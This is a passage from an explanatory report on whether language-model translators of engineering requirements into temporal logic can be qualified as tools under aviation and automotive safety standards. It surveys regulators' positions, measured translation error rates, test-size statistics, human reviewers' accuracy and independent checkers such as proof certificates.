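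To extend the results to other sentences, the team would need equivalence classes, which grammar does not provide. "The relief valve shall stay open until pressure is normal" has the same form as "The pump shall run until the tank is full". But whoever wrote the pump requirement may well mean that the tank must eventually be full, since filling it is the purpose of running the pump. The pump requirement would then need U, even though W is right for a requirement that covers only the valve. A correct formula for one sentence is therefore weak evidence about the other. The team could group sentences by meaning instead, but somebody would first have to work out what each new sentence means, which is most of the translator's job.

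Random sampling does not require classes. The team could draw sentences from its own requirements documents, have trusted people write the formulas, and use them to estimate how often the translator is wrong. But neither DO-330 nor Clause 11 specifies an acceptable error rate, so the team would also have to persuade the authority or assessor that its estimated rate was low enough.

### Evidence about training instead of design

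"Learning assurance" is EASA's term for gathering evidence about how a developer trained a model and how well it performs. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, explains that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. The developer declares the conditions in which the model has to work. For a camera that looks for runways, these might be a range of weather, light and approach angles. The developer also selects and labels data that represent those conditions, and verifies the trained model's performance, including its robustness and its ability to generalise to new data.

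Doing the same for a translator would be hard. Suppliers train general-purpose models on enormous amounts of text that nobody selected for translating requirements. A project could train one further on its own sentence-formula pairs and document that stage properly, but it would still know little about the earlier training. The labels would be formulas, so the project would need the same trusted judges as for testing. "Requirements in English" is also a much vaguer set of conditions than a range of light levels.

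The documents on learning assurance mostly concern AI inside the product. EASA's concept paper on AI classifies systems by how they work with a human end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Slides by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate line of work from both the concept paper and the rulemaking, in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027. A translator that drafts formulas for an engineer may therefore fall outside the concept paper's levels, even though Level 1 covers assistance to people.

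ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, is the aviation industry's planned standard for machine learning. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the standard's subject as AI "embedded into aerial vehicle and ground equipment", which leaves out development tools.

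Even as a template for tool evidence, ED-324 would fit a language model badly. The August 2025 draft covers only models that are trained on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and do not keep learning in use. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token in ordinary text, and many then go through reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later issue of the standard. The draft also excludes functions more critical than level C. A project could still propose some of the draft's methods to an authority as an alternative to DO-330.

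ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in a car's safety-related functions and includes a life cycle for the data developers use. Ramesh reports that its committee is planning extensions on AI-based tools and on the use of language models in development, so the published edition does not yet cover those topics.

A more general technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, does consider AI as a development tool. According to Validas, the report assigns usage level B1 to AI that makes automatic decisions during development and B2 to AI that only assists engineers. A translator whose formulas nobody reviews would presumably be B1. This classification helps describe the risk, but Validas goes back to ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 for evidence about the tool. The draft standard ISO 22440 may go further. Its Appendix C is specifically about classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based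 Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

### What authorities and companies have said

As of early December 2026, no aviation or automotive authority appears to have ruled on whether a generative model can qualify as a development tool. EASA comes closest in a September 2026 conference paper, which says that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If an organisation uses unverified output for work that affects safety, EASA wants it to qualify the tool, with more evidence where the risk is greater. EASA does not rule out qualifying AI tools, and it applies much the same principle to them as DO-178C and DO-330 apply to other tools. But the paper is a contribution to international discussion, not a rule, and it does not explain what evidence could support qualifying an opaque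 tool.

EASA's formal rulemaking has not answered that question either. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Its technical scope includes generative AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. That proposal would be a natural place for the "domain-specific, risk-based filter" that EASA wants to use to decide which AI tools need qualification.

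In the US, the research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also discusses AI on the aircraft, for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. The FAA does not seem to have published separate guidance on qualifying generative tools, so an applicant would have to start from DO-330. NASA is more cautious. Its software engineering handbook explicitly covers large language models and recommends that projects use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls.

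Medical regulation has a similar gap. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that experts asked the US Food and Drug Administration how it would treat language models that help develop or manufacture a product but are not part of it.

Some people in industry think the standards have to change. In the talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded software company Wind River, argues that AI tools do not really fit the determinism and predictability of existing qualification processes. Charrier wants a human in the loop until someone updates the standard. Charrier also asks how the developer trained the AI and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives or explain its decisions. TQL-5 does not require answers about training or explanations, but a user would find it hard to justify relying on unreviewed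 formulas without some estimate of the errors.

Manufacturers are adopting generative AI anyway, often for work that people can review. Airbus intends to use Mistral AI's models first for documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). Corporate Jet Investor's *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026) reports that Beyond Aero, a hydrogen-electric aircraft developer, has built its own system of AI agents for engineering. Neither company claims certification credit for unchecked formulas in its announcement.

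A project that uses Boeing AI comes closer to specification translation. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuned language models that write textual high-level requirements and model-based low-level requirements, from which the system derives tests. The developers designed the system to align with DO-331, the supplement on model-based development. They assess the tests by inserting single faults into sample models and checking whether the tests detect them. This is a useful measure of the tests' sensitivity, and it doesn't require a person to judge each result. But if the language model has mistranslated a requirement, the tests may detect every inserted fault and still enforce the wrong behaviour.

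## How often do language-model translators err, and how much testing would show that they rarely do?

In tests published in November 2026, the more accurate of two leading language models mistranslated about 3% of commands to a robot rover and about a quarter of sentences with nested conditions. To show with 95% confidence that a translator errs less than 1% of the time, a team would need to test at least 299 sentences and find no errors. None of the studies below found an error rate near 1% on real engineering requirements.

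### Fifteen requirements, 450 formulas

Newcomb and Ochoa ran the most detailed study of accuracy on ordinary requirements. They took 15 requirements from seven documents, rated them from easy to very hard, and had each of six models translate every requirement five times. The prompt contained two worked examples and asked for a short explanation with each formula. The researchers then judged all 450 formulas by hand, using their own translations as a guide but also accepting other formulas that captured the requirement's meaning.

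| Model | Attempts that were correct | Requirements with at least one correct attempt in five | Pairs of attempts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% | 43% |

About a quarter of the formulas were wrong. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it often expressed the same meaning in different ways. Every model failed all five attempts at one or two requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa consider the first column the most relevant to industry, since a team that generates five formulas needs someone who can tell which one is right.

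Only two formulas had faulty syntax. The most common problem, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. Some of the other faults were less serious, such as the 12 answers that defined a signal and never used it, so the overall error rate may somewhat overstate how often the meaning was wrong.

The researchers' difficulty ratings didn't always match how well the models did. All 30 attempts at one "hard" requirement were correct, probably because its text set out the conditions explicitly. The models did much worse on short requirements about permission. Under one of these, only the person who started a call can talk, and everyone else can only listen. Just 27% of attempts were right, and many of the wrong ones covered the talker or the listeners but not both.

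The requirement that forbids manual override under EMCON and HERO had the lowest score, 17%. GPT 5-mini's formula, G((automatic and not EMCON and not HERO) implies X override), reverses the implication needed for an exception. Swapping the two sides gives G((automatic and X override) implies (not EMCON and not HERO)). The table compares the two formulas at a step where automatic mode is on.

| Conditions now | Override at the next step | GPT 5-mini's formula | Reversed formula |
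|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | allowed | holds | holds |
| Normal | refused | violated | holds |
| EMCON | allowed | holds | violated |
| EMCON | refused | holds | holds |

The requirement forbids the case in the third row, and only the reversed formula rules it out. But a system that never allowed override would satisfy the reversed formula, so a complete translation needs both implications. The prompt did not permit the operator "if and only if", which combines them, so a model had to write out both.

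### Newer models

These six models date from 2025. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models while developing a small translator that can run on a robot. They counted a formula as correct only if a program confirmed that it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Test sentences | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
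|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a robot that visits places and carries objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences with nested conditions | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands to a rover in a mine | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Each model ran only once, and GPT-6 Astra ran at low reasoning effort, so it might do better at a higher setting. The rover scores are the best, but the rover's commands all come from eleven families of patterns, and the models received a list of the 36 signals that a formula could use. A project that restricted its authors to a few sentence patterns might get similar results.

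Translators score considerably lower on complex formulas. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules and had three language models paraphrase the results. This gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew and as their temporal operators were nested more deeply. Few engineers would write a requirement that resembles a random formula, so these scores are a poor guide to the error rate to expect in a project.

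Aerospace requirements are closer to what a qualified translator would have to handle. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, given no examples, correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a data dictionary to link technical phrases to the software's variables, had a language model rewrite each requirement in a template language, and converted the template to LTL with fixed rules. On 79 requirements from spacecraft control systems, they report 85% precision (normally the share of the formulas produced that are correct) and 88% recall (the share of the correct formulas that the system found).

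Legal text is even harder to translate. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) translated sections of Virginia's driving code, which averaged 273 words each. Instructions in a standard robot dataset averaged nine. Two language models each translated every text at two temperature settings, producing four formulas per text. All four had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the driving laws.

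Nobody had reference formulas for these laws, so the researchers could only partially check the final formula for each. They took one of the shortest runs that violated the formula and asked human raters whether it also broke the law. For 89 of 106 laws, most raters were sure that it did. Some of the other 17 formulas may be correct, because raters who were unsure had to answer no. The check could also have missed errors in the 89, since it used only one run per formula, and that run could reveal only whether the formula was too strict.

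*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. The later rover result is well below 10%, but the rover's commands are much more restricted.

Automatic checks remove only some of the errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) built a translator on a small, older language model and rejected formulas that were malformed, contradictory or always true. These checks still passed 71.6% of the wrong formulas. They examined 100 of these and found that 41 had operators in the wrong place, while 28 confused U with W or with a related operator, as a translator might in the relief-valve requirement.

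### Errors in the tests themselves

A published error rate counts every disagreement with the reference formula, even when the fault lies in the reference or the sentence. Bayat and colleagues had people review only the paraphrases on which every model had scored zero, so their changes could not have lowered any score. The reviewers rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points.

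Saha and colleagues audited four widely used test sets. In one, 76 of the 100 test pairs also appeared in the training data. Two others contained many sentences like "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there", which leaves open whether the robot may visit B before A. The researchers removed 60 such pairs, about 31% of the two sets. The accuracy of ordinary prompting then rose from 86% to 93% on one set and from 77% to 97% on the other. The cleaned sets are a fairer test, but they are probably easier than real requirements documents, which contain ambiguous sentences too.

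Using a language model to grade the answers does not solve the problem. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) compared several language models with human experts as graders of translations into a related logic, which describes what groups of agents can achieve. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable graders because they rejected too many answers that matched the reference in meaning.

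Even very short test sentences can be ambiguous. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step, the next step or any later step.

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a translator gets each sentence wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it translates n test sentences without an error is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the team needs enough sentences to make this chance at most 5%:

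(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Tan cites the equivalent rule that n tests without an error support an upper limit of about 3/n on p. For p = 1%, the exact formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

If the team allows one error, it has to add the probability of exactly one error:

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

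| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to decide before testing how many errors it will allow. If it plans 299 tests but extends the series to 473 whenever it sees one error, a translator with a 1% error rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A translator's true error rate also has to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. A translator with a true error rate of 0.5% would translate 299 sentences without an error only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a translator would have to make only about one error in 2,800 sentences. A translator with the 2.8% error rate that Claude Opus 5.5 had on the rover commands would have about a one in 5,000 chance of passing.

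By the same formula, even perfect results on a small test set prove little. If a model had translated all 15 of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements correctly, that would have shown only that its error rate was below about 18%. For the 79 spacecraft requirements, the limit would be 3.7%.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes the tests are independent, so each one has to use a different requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa's 450 formulas are not 450 independent tests, because a model that mistranslates an exception once will probably do so again. Schön and colleagues used 1,992 nested sentences, but these are eight wordings each of 249 formulas, and a model may well fail several wordings of one formula for the same reason.

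Tan lists three further conditions for relying on such statistics. The sentences must come from a recurring population, the translator's configuration must stay fixed, and the reference answers must be trustworthy.

The first condition means the team should draw its test sentences at random from requirements like those the translator will handle later. A result for robot commands would not apply to a flight control system, and a result for last year's aircraft may not apply to this year's if the new project has more requirements about permissions and exceptions. Even an average over the right population can hide a serious weakness. If 1% of the requirements contain an exception and the translator gets all of those wrong but the rest right, its overall error rate is only 1%.

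The second condition covers the model, its instructions and the surrounding software. If the team changes the instructions after a failed test, the next series has to start from zero with new sentences. Otherwise, the translator might pass because the team had adjusted it to the old ones.

The third condition takes the most work to meet because there is no test oracle. A project with 1,000 requirements would have to formalise almost a third of them by hand to get 299 test sentences, and at an error rate of 1% it could still expect about seven wrong formulas among the other 701. A project with 300 requirements would have to formalise all but one by hand, so it would have no reason to use the translator. The effort makes more sense for a company that expects to use the same translator on many similar projects.

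The team could let the translator decline difficult sentences, so that the error rate covers only the formulas it returns. Tan combines a limit on that error rate with a minimum share of accepted cases, since a translator that declined almost everything could look very accurate. The 299 tests would then have to be sentences the translator accepted. If it declined 40% of sentences, the team would need to test about 500.

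### Why aviation does not certify software by its failure rate

Even a successful test of this kind would not fit easily into aviation's rules. DO-178C's software levels determine what evidence a project must produce and do not represent failure rates. The document also gives no guidance on using reliability models to predict how often software will fail, because its committee lacked confidence in the results of the available methods.

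The main difficulty is that testing cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that people expect of the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* both reached this conclusion in 1993. For a catastrophic failure on an airliner, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand computers running side by side.

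Littlewood and Strigini also show that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about one half. The same is true of a translator. Suppose that before testing, every error rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. After 299 correct translations, the chance that the next 299 will all be correct is 300/599, or just over one half.

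A translator arguably needs far less reliability than flight software, because it works on the ground, where its mistakes can still be caught. When engineers use a formula only for a proof, a wrong formula leads to a failure in flight only if nobody notices it and the software also contains a fault that the right formula would have exposed. If the translator gets 1% of formulas wrong and later checks catch 90% of those, one formula in 1,000 is wrong and unnoticed. Testing can establish an error rate of 1%, so the 1993 arguments do not rule out statistical evidence for a tool used in this way.

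This reply is sound, but the multiplication underestimates the number of unnoticed errors if the checks tend to miss the kinds of error that the translator tends to make. Suppose that 28% of the wrong formulas confuse U, W and similar operators, as in Quansah and Bonnah's sample, and that the checks catch none of these and 90% of the others. The checks then miss about 35% of wrong formulas instead of 10%, so three or four in every 1,000 formulas are wrong and go unnoticed.

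The reply is also much weaker when another program compiles the formula into a monitor or controller, because the mistake is then in the product itself and is present on every flight. For proofs, a reasonable target error rate depends partly on how often the specialists who write formulas today get them wrong.

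## How reliable are the people whose work the translator would replace?

A tool can qualify without being perfect. According to DO-178C, as quoted by LDRA, qualification should ensure that a tool provides "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it eliminates, reduces or automates. For a specification translator, those processes are a specialist writing a formula and somebody else reviewing it.

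The best argument for qualifying an imperfect translator is that specialists may make more mistakes than it does. If specialists get 10% of their formulas wrong and the translator gets 5% wrong, a project that switched to the translator would start with fewer wrong formulas. An authority that rejected the translator for its mistakes would be holding it to a higher standard than the people it would replace.

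The comparison has to cover the whole process, though, including review. If reviewers catch half of the specialists' errors, only 5% of the formulas are still wrong afterwards, and an unreviewed translator would do no better. Equal confidence also differs slightly from an equal error rate. DO-178C sets no error rate for manual work, so somebody would first have to measure how often people get formulas wrong.

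### Writing a formula and reading one

Greenman and colleagues tested students in a university logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL, most of whom worked in formal methods. The participants translated short English sentences into LTL and short formulas into English. The sentences described simple devices, such as a panel of three coloured lights.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a sentence: "The Red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first." A correct translation is (not red) U (red and X(G(not red))). Someone who forgot the G would write (not red) U (red and X(not red)), which lets the light come on again later.

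| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

The 28% figure for the researchers is rough because each researcher translated only two sentences into LTL. Some of the students' errors were also debatable, because 18 of the first class's formulas counted as wrong fitted another reasonable reading of the sentence.

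The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", as in the example above. This usually makes a formula too weak. Among the language-model formulas that Newcomb and Ochoa judged, the most common fault was also leaving out part of the requirement.

Many people confused U with W when reading formulas. About half of the first class and nine of the 11 students in the second class thought U meant that the second condition might never happen. Two of the researchers did too. A reviewer with this misconception would read the strong version of the relief-valve formula, G(high implies X(open U normal)), as the weak one, and would wrongly approve it if the author wanted the weak version.

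The researchers' error rate is close to the one in four that Newcomb and Ochoa found for language models, but the two tests are hardly comparable. The models translated real requirements, which are harder than sentences about coloured lights. The researchers were also unpaid volunteers filling in a survey, whereas a specialist on a project can ask the author what a sentence means and test the formula in a model checker.

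If the researchers' figure did apply to a project, the standard would be easy to meet. Suppose specialists get 28% of formulas wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, so 14% of formulas are still wrong after review. A team could show with 95% confidence that its translator's error rate is below 14% if the translator handled just 20 test sentences without an error. An authority would probably want the project to measure its own specialists on its own requirements instead. To mark their work, the project would need trusted formulas, which would have to come from other specialists.

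### Judging a finished specification

Reviewing a formula is a different task from writing one, because the reviewer has to decide whether every run the formula permits is acceptable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical signals and time limits. Of their 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods.

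Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. If it was invalid, the participant had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or whether some plans that satisfied it would lose.

On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid specifications but misjudged more than half of those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking.

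Some results also cast doubt on two obvious remedies. Replacing the formulas with English text or decision trees did not significantly change accuracy, although people preferred the English. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants only had to decide whether a specification was valid or invalid. One group answered without drawing anything. The others had to draw three winning plans before they could approve a specification, or one losing plan before they could reject it. For some of those who drew plans, a program also checked that each plan satisfied the specification.

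The average score was 65%, against 50% for guessing. The two groups that drew plans took roughly twice as long as the group that simply answered, but their scores of 66% and 67% were not significantly higher than its 62%. This study did not find that people judged valid specifications better than invalid ones, so the tendency to approve may depend on how researchers set up the task.

Participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it than those who correctly rejected one. They understood the formula well enough to give examples, but had not found a plan that satisfied it but still lost. An engineer could make the same mistake with the weak version of the relief-valve formula by imagining several runs in which the valve opens and pressure falls, without considering a valve that is too small.

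More practice might help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that gives learners exercises targeting their earlier mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common misconception again concerned "always". These totals show what people find difficult, but not whether the exercises make them better reviewers.

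### Approving what a machine proposes

People who check a machine's work may also trust it too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An engineer might approve a wrong formula because the translator wrote it, or overlook an ambiguity because the translator did not report one. Tan summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it.

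Tan also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Language models readily produce a fluent explanation with each formula, which may persuade a reviewer without helping them find errors.

Reviewers could approve more wrong formulas with a more accurate translator if they become less careful. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to monitor a system poorly if it is highly reliable, and even with unreliable systems they detect fewer errors than when they do the work by hand. In an invented example, a translator gets 10% of formulas wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all formulas are wrong and approved. A new version gets only 3% wrong, but the reviewers relax and catch only 30% of the errors, so 2.1% of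 all formulas are wrong and approved. However, research on automation bias mostly concerns tasks other than reading formulas.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, studied a task much closer to reviewing a translator's output. For each of four problems, they gave people an English description and four candidate regular expressions, which are patterns that define what text a program should accept. A language model wrote candidates for two of the problems, and the researchers deliberately included common mistakes in the candidates they wrote for the other two. Participants could choose a candidate, say none was right or say they were unsure.

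Of the 50 people who worked from the list alone, between 22% and 62% answered each problem correctly. In one problem, none of the listed candidates was right, and only 26% noticed. Another required a pattern for words of at least two letters, using only a and b, with a b in every even position. Nineteen people chose a pattern that accepts "ab" and "abab" but wrongly rejects "aba". Of the 13 people who said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, none got both of these problems right.

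Other participants used a tool called PICK, in which people mark whether the pattern should accept specific pieces of text. The tool eliminates the candidates that don't match their answers. On the two problems just described, between 60% and 72% of these participants were right. The tool made less difference on the other two, where people working from the list had done better.

The researchers also tried PICK with LTL, showing people runs instead of pieces of text. Novices did as well as people with training in the subject. Prasad and colleagues report that participants judged a median of eight to 13 runs per problem, and that the number rose with the number of candidates. For the relief valve, such a tool could find the run that distinguishes U from W and show it to an engineer who cannot read LTL.

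Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, also favour showing people runs, because inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing one. Their method looks for runs that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates whichever answer the user gives. In one example, three questions were enough to pick one of nine candidates. But they simulated the user with answers taken from an expert's formula, so their results show how many questions a person would face but not how often that person would answer wrongly.

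For that study, experts listed every reasonable interpretation of each requirement that they could think of. They accepted 64 different formulas for one requirement in a set about a medical ventilator. A reviewer who sees only one of these formulas may find it reasonable and approve it without asking which one the author meant.

### Review on paper and in practice

Both standards let a project avoid qualifying the translator by reviewing its output, but they treat the quality of the review differently. Under DO-178C, the project has to satisfy the verification objectives, but nobody has to show what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a translator writes 1,000 formulas for level A software, 30 of them wrong, and engineers build from them. The translator would need qualification at TQL-1 if nobody reviewed its output. A review that meets the objectives on paper removes that requirement,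 even if it catches only half of the errors and leaves 15 wrong formulas.

Under ISO 26262, the quality of the review affects the tool confidence level, and scores like those in the laboratory studies would not justify a TD1 rating. An assessor could still accept that rating if the project described its review procedure convincingly and nobody asked for measurements.

Defenders of review can fairly reply that certified projects do not use reviewers like these participants. Most of the people in Siu and colleagues' study came from a pool of volunteers, had never seen the game before and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. Professional reviewers know the system, follow checklists, can question the author and may have to answer for a failure. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their scores to real validation work. They also cite experiments by Vinter in which years of experience with formal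 methods predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Certified projects also have other forms of verification, such as independent review at levels A and B and the tests that engineers still run.

This is a good reason not to treat 45% or 65% as an estimate of how well professionals review formulas, but it is less convincing as evidence that their reviews catch nearly everything. The researchers who already knew LTL got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, and regular users of regular expressions did badly at choosing among candidates.

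Extra layers also help less when people share a misconception. If two reviewers each miss half the errors for unrelated reasons, a quarter get past both. If they miss the same half because both read U as W, the second reviewer catches nothing new.

The reply also weakens the case for qualifying the translator. If professional reviewers are much better than the people in these experiments, the process the translator would replace is better too, and an unreviewed translator has to match it. If professionals are not much better, the translator has a lower standard to meet, but a project that keeps the review instead gets little protection from it. Someone who argues for the translator because people make many mistakes cannot also rely on those people to catch the translator's mistakes.

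A project could test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong formulas among the translator's output. If the reviewers caught all of 29 independently chosen errors, the project could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to resemble the translator's own, including formulas that confuse U with W or mishandle exceptions. The result might still be too favourable, because people monitor a system more carefully when it fails more often, and planting errors makes the translator look less reliable than it is. For the same reason, it might be worth planting errors after the trial too, to keep reviewers alert.

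## Can an independent check replace qualification of the translator?

A project can often avoid qualifying a complicated tool by qualifying a simpler one that checks each of its outputs. Researchers have built such checkers for a model checker and for part of a compiler. A checker for a specification translator would have to compare a formula with a sentence that has no exact meaning. Programs can still catch some wrong formulas, but a person has to decide whether a formula matches what the sentence's author meant.

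### A second tool checks the first

DO-330 covers this arrangement in FAQ D.7, which asks how one might use a qualified tool to verify the outputs of an unqualified one. Pothon works through the case of a code generator. The project leaves its generator unqualified and adds a second generator and a comparison program, which it can combine in two ways:

- With the redundancy method, both generators translate the same model, and the comparison program compares the two versions of the code.
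- With the feedback method, the second tool works backwards. It rebuilds a model from the first generator's code, and the comparison program compares this model with the original.

The first generator needs no qualification because the project verifies its output. The second generator and the comparison program together need only TQL-5, even for level A software.

The check is of little use if both generators make the same mistake, so FAQ D.7 suggests having separate teams develop the tools or using a different technical approach for the second tool. Pothon adds that the tools cannot share code libraries. Even two tools written in the same programming language might not count as dissimilar, because they would depend on the same compiler or interpreter.

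The checker's operational requirements are difficult to write because they must cover all the translation rules of a qualified code generator. The generator's requirements specify the exact code for each element of a model, and the checker's requirements must call for an error report if the code for that element is anything else. The checker also needs rules for matters that a comparison cannot settle, since two matching programs can both break the project's coding standard. According to Pothon, projects have used this approach successfully for simple outputs such as configuration files. For code generated from a design model, they usually need several tools and some manual review.

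### The credit that a checker does not earn

A project that qualifies its code generator can sometimes drop tests of the compiled program, because the qualification included equivalent tests. If the project instead checks the output of an unqualified generator, nobody has run those tests, so it still has to test the compiled program. The project can claim credit only for checking the source code. If it also used the checker's results to justify cutting other work, criterion 2 would apply to the checker.

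Using more unqualified tools does not replace qualification. Pothon writes that "n x 0 = 0 for any n", although projects have occasionally been allowed to use two unqualified file-comparison programs in place of a qualified one. In airborne software, two dissimilar programs that do the same job can sometimes each have a lower software level than a single program would need. Pothon does not think this rule applies to tools, because their errors do not affect safety directly.

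At levels A and B, a criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4, but Pothon suggests that two dissimilar tools that do the same verification might each need only TQL-5. A language model cannot meet TQL-4, but two language-model translators at TQL-5 might support a proof that replaces tests, if the authority accepted both the lower level and the claim that the translators are dissimilar. Each translator would still have to meet the user's objectives, including those on fidelity.

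DO-330 lists dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method of qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software could not agree on dissimilar tools in 2015, but in a short 2017 paper, *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools*, it disagreed with that description. In the Forum's view, using dissimilar tools changes which tools need qualification and at what level, and the project must then meet DO-330's objectives for those levels as usual. Pothon had made the same argument. The paper does not give any levels, so a project has to agree them with its authority.

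### Kind 2 and its proof certificates

The approach looks more promising for model checkers, because their results can be fairly easy to check even though the programs themselves are complicated. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the agency had Rockwell Collins study the question from 2014 to 2016, with help from the University of Iowa. The team carried out a simulated qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team also investigated an alternative, in which Kind 2 supplies a proof certificate with each result and the project qualifies only the program that checks the certificates.

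An independent check is worth trying because the software that would otherwise need qualification is so large. Kind 2 relies on SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The slides *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* put the major solvers at 100,000 to 250,000 lines of code. People still find bugs in mature solvers, and the slides call traditional qualification infeasible.

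Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, explain the certificates with a small program. It has two inputs, a and b, and one output, c. In the first cycle c is 1, and in every later cycle c is either its own previous value or a + b, whichever is larger. Kind 2 has to prove that c is positive whenever a and b are both positive. The certificate is a statement for which a solver can confirm three things:

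1. The statement is true in the first cycle. Here c is 1, which is positive.
2. If the statement is true in one cycle, it is true in the next. If a and b are positive, so is a + b, and c is at least as large.
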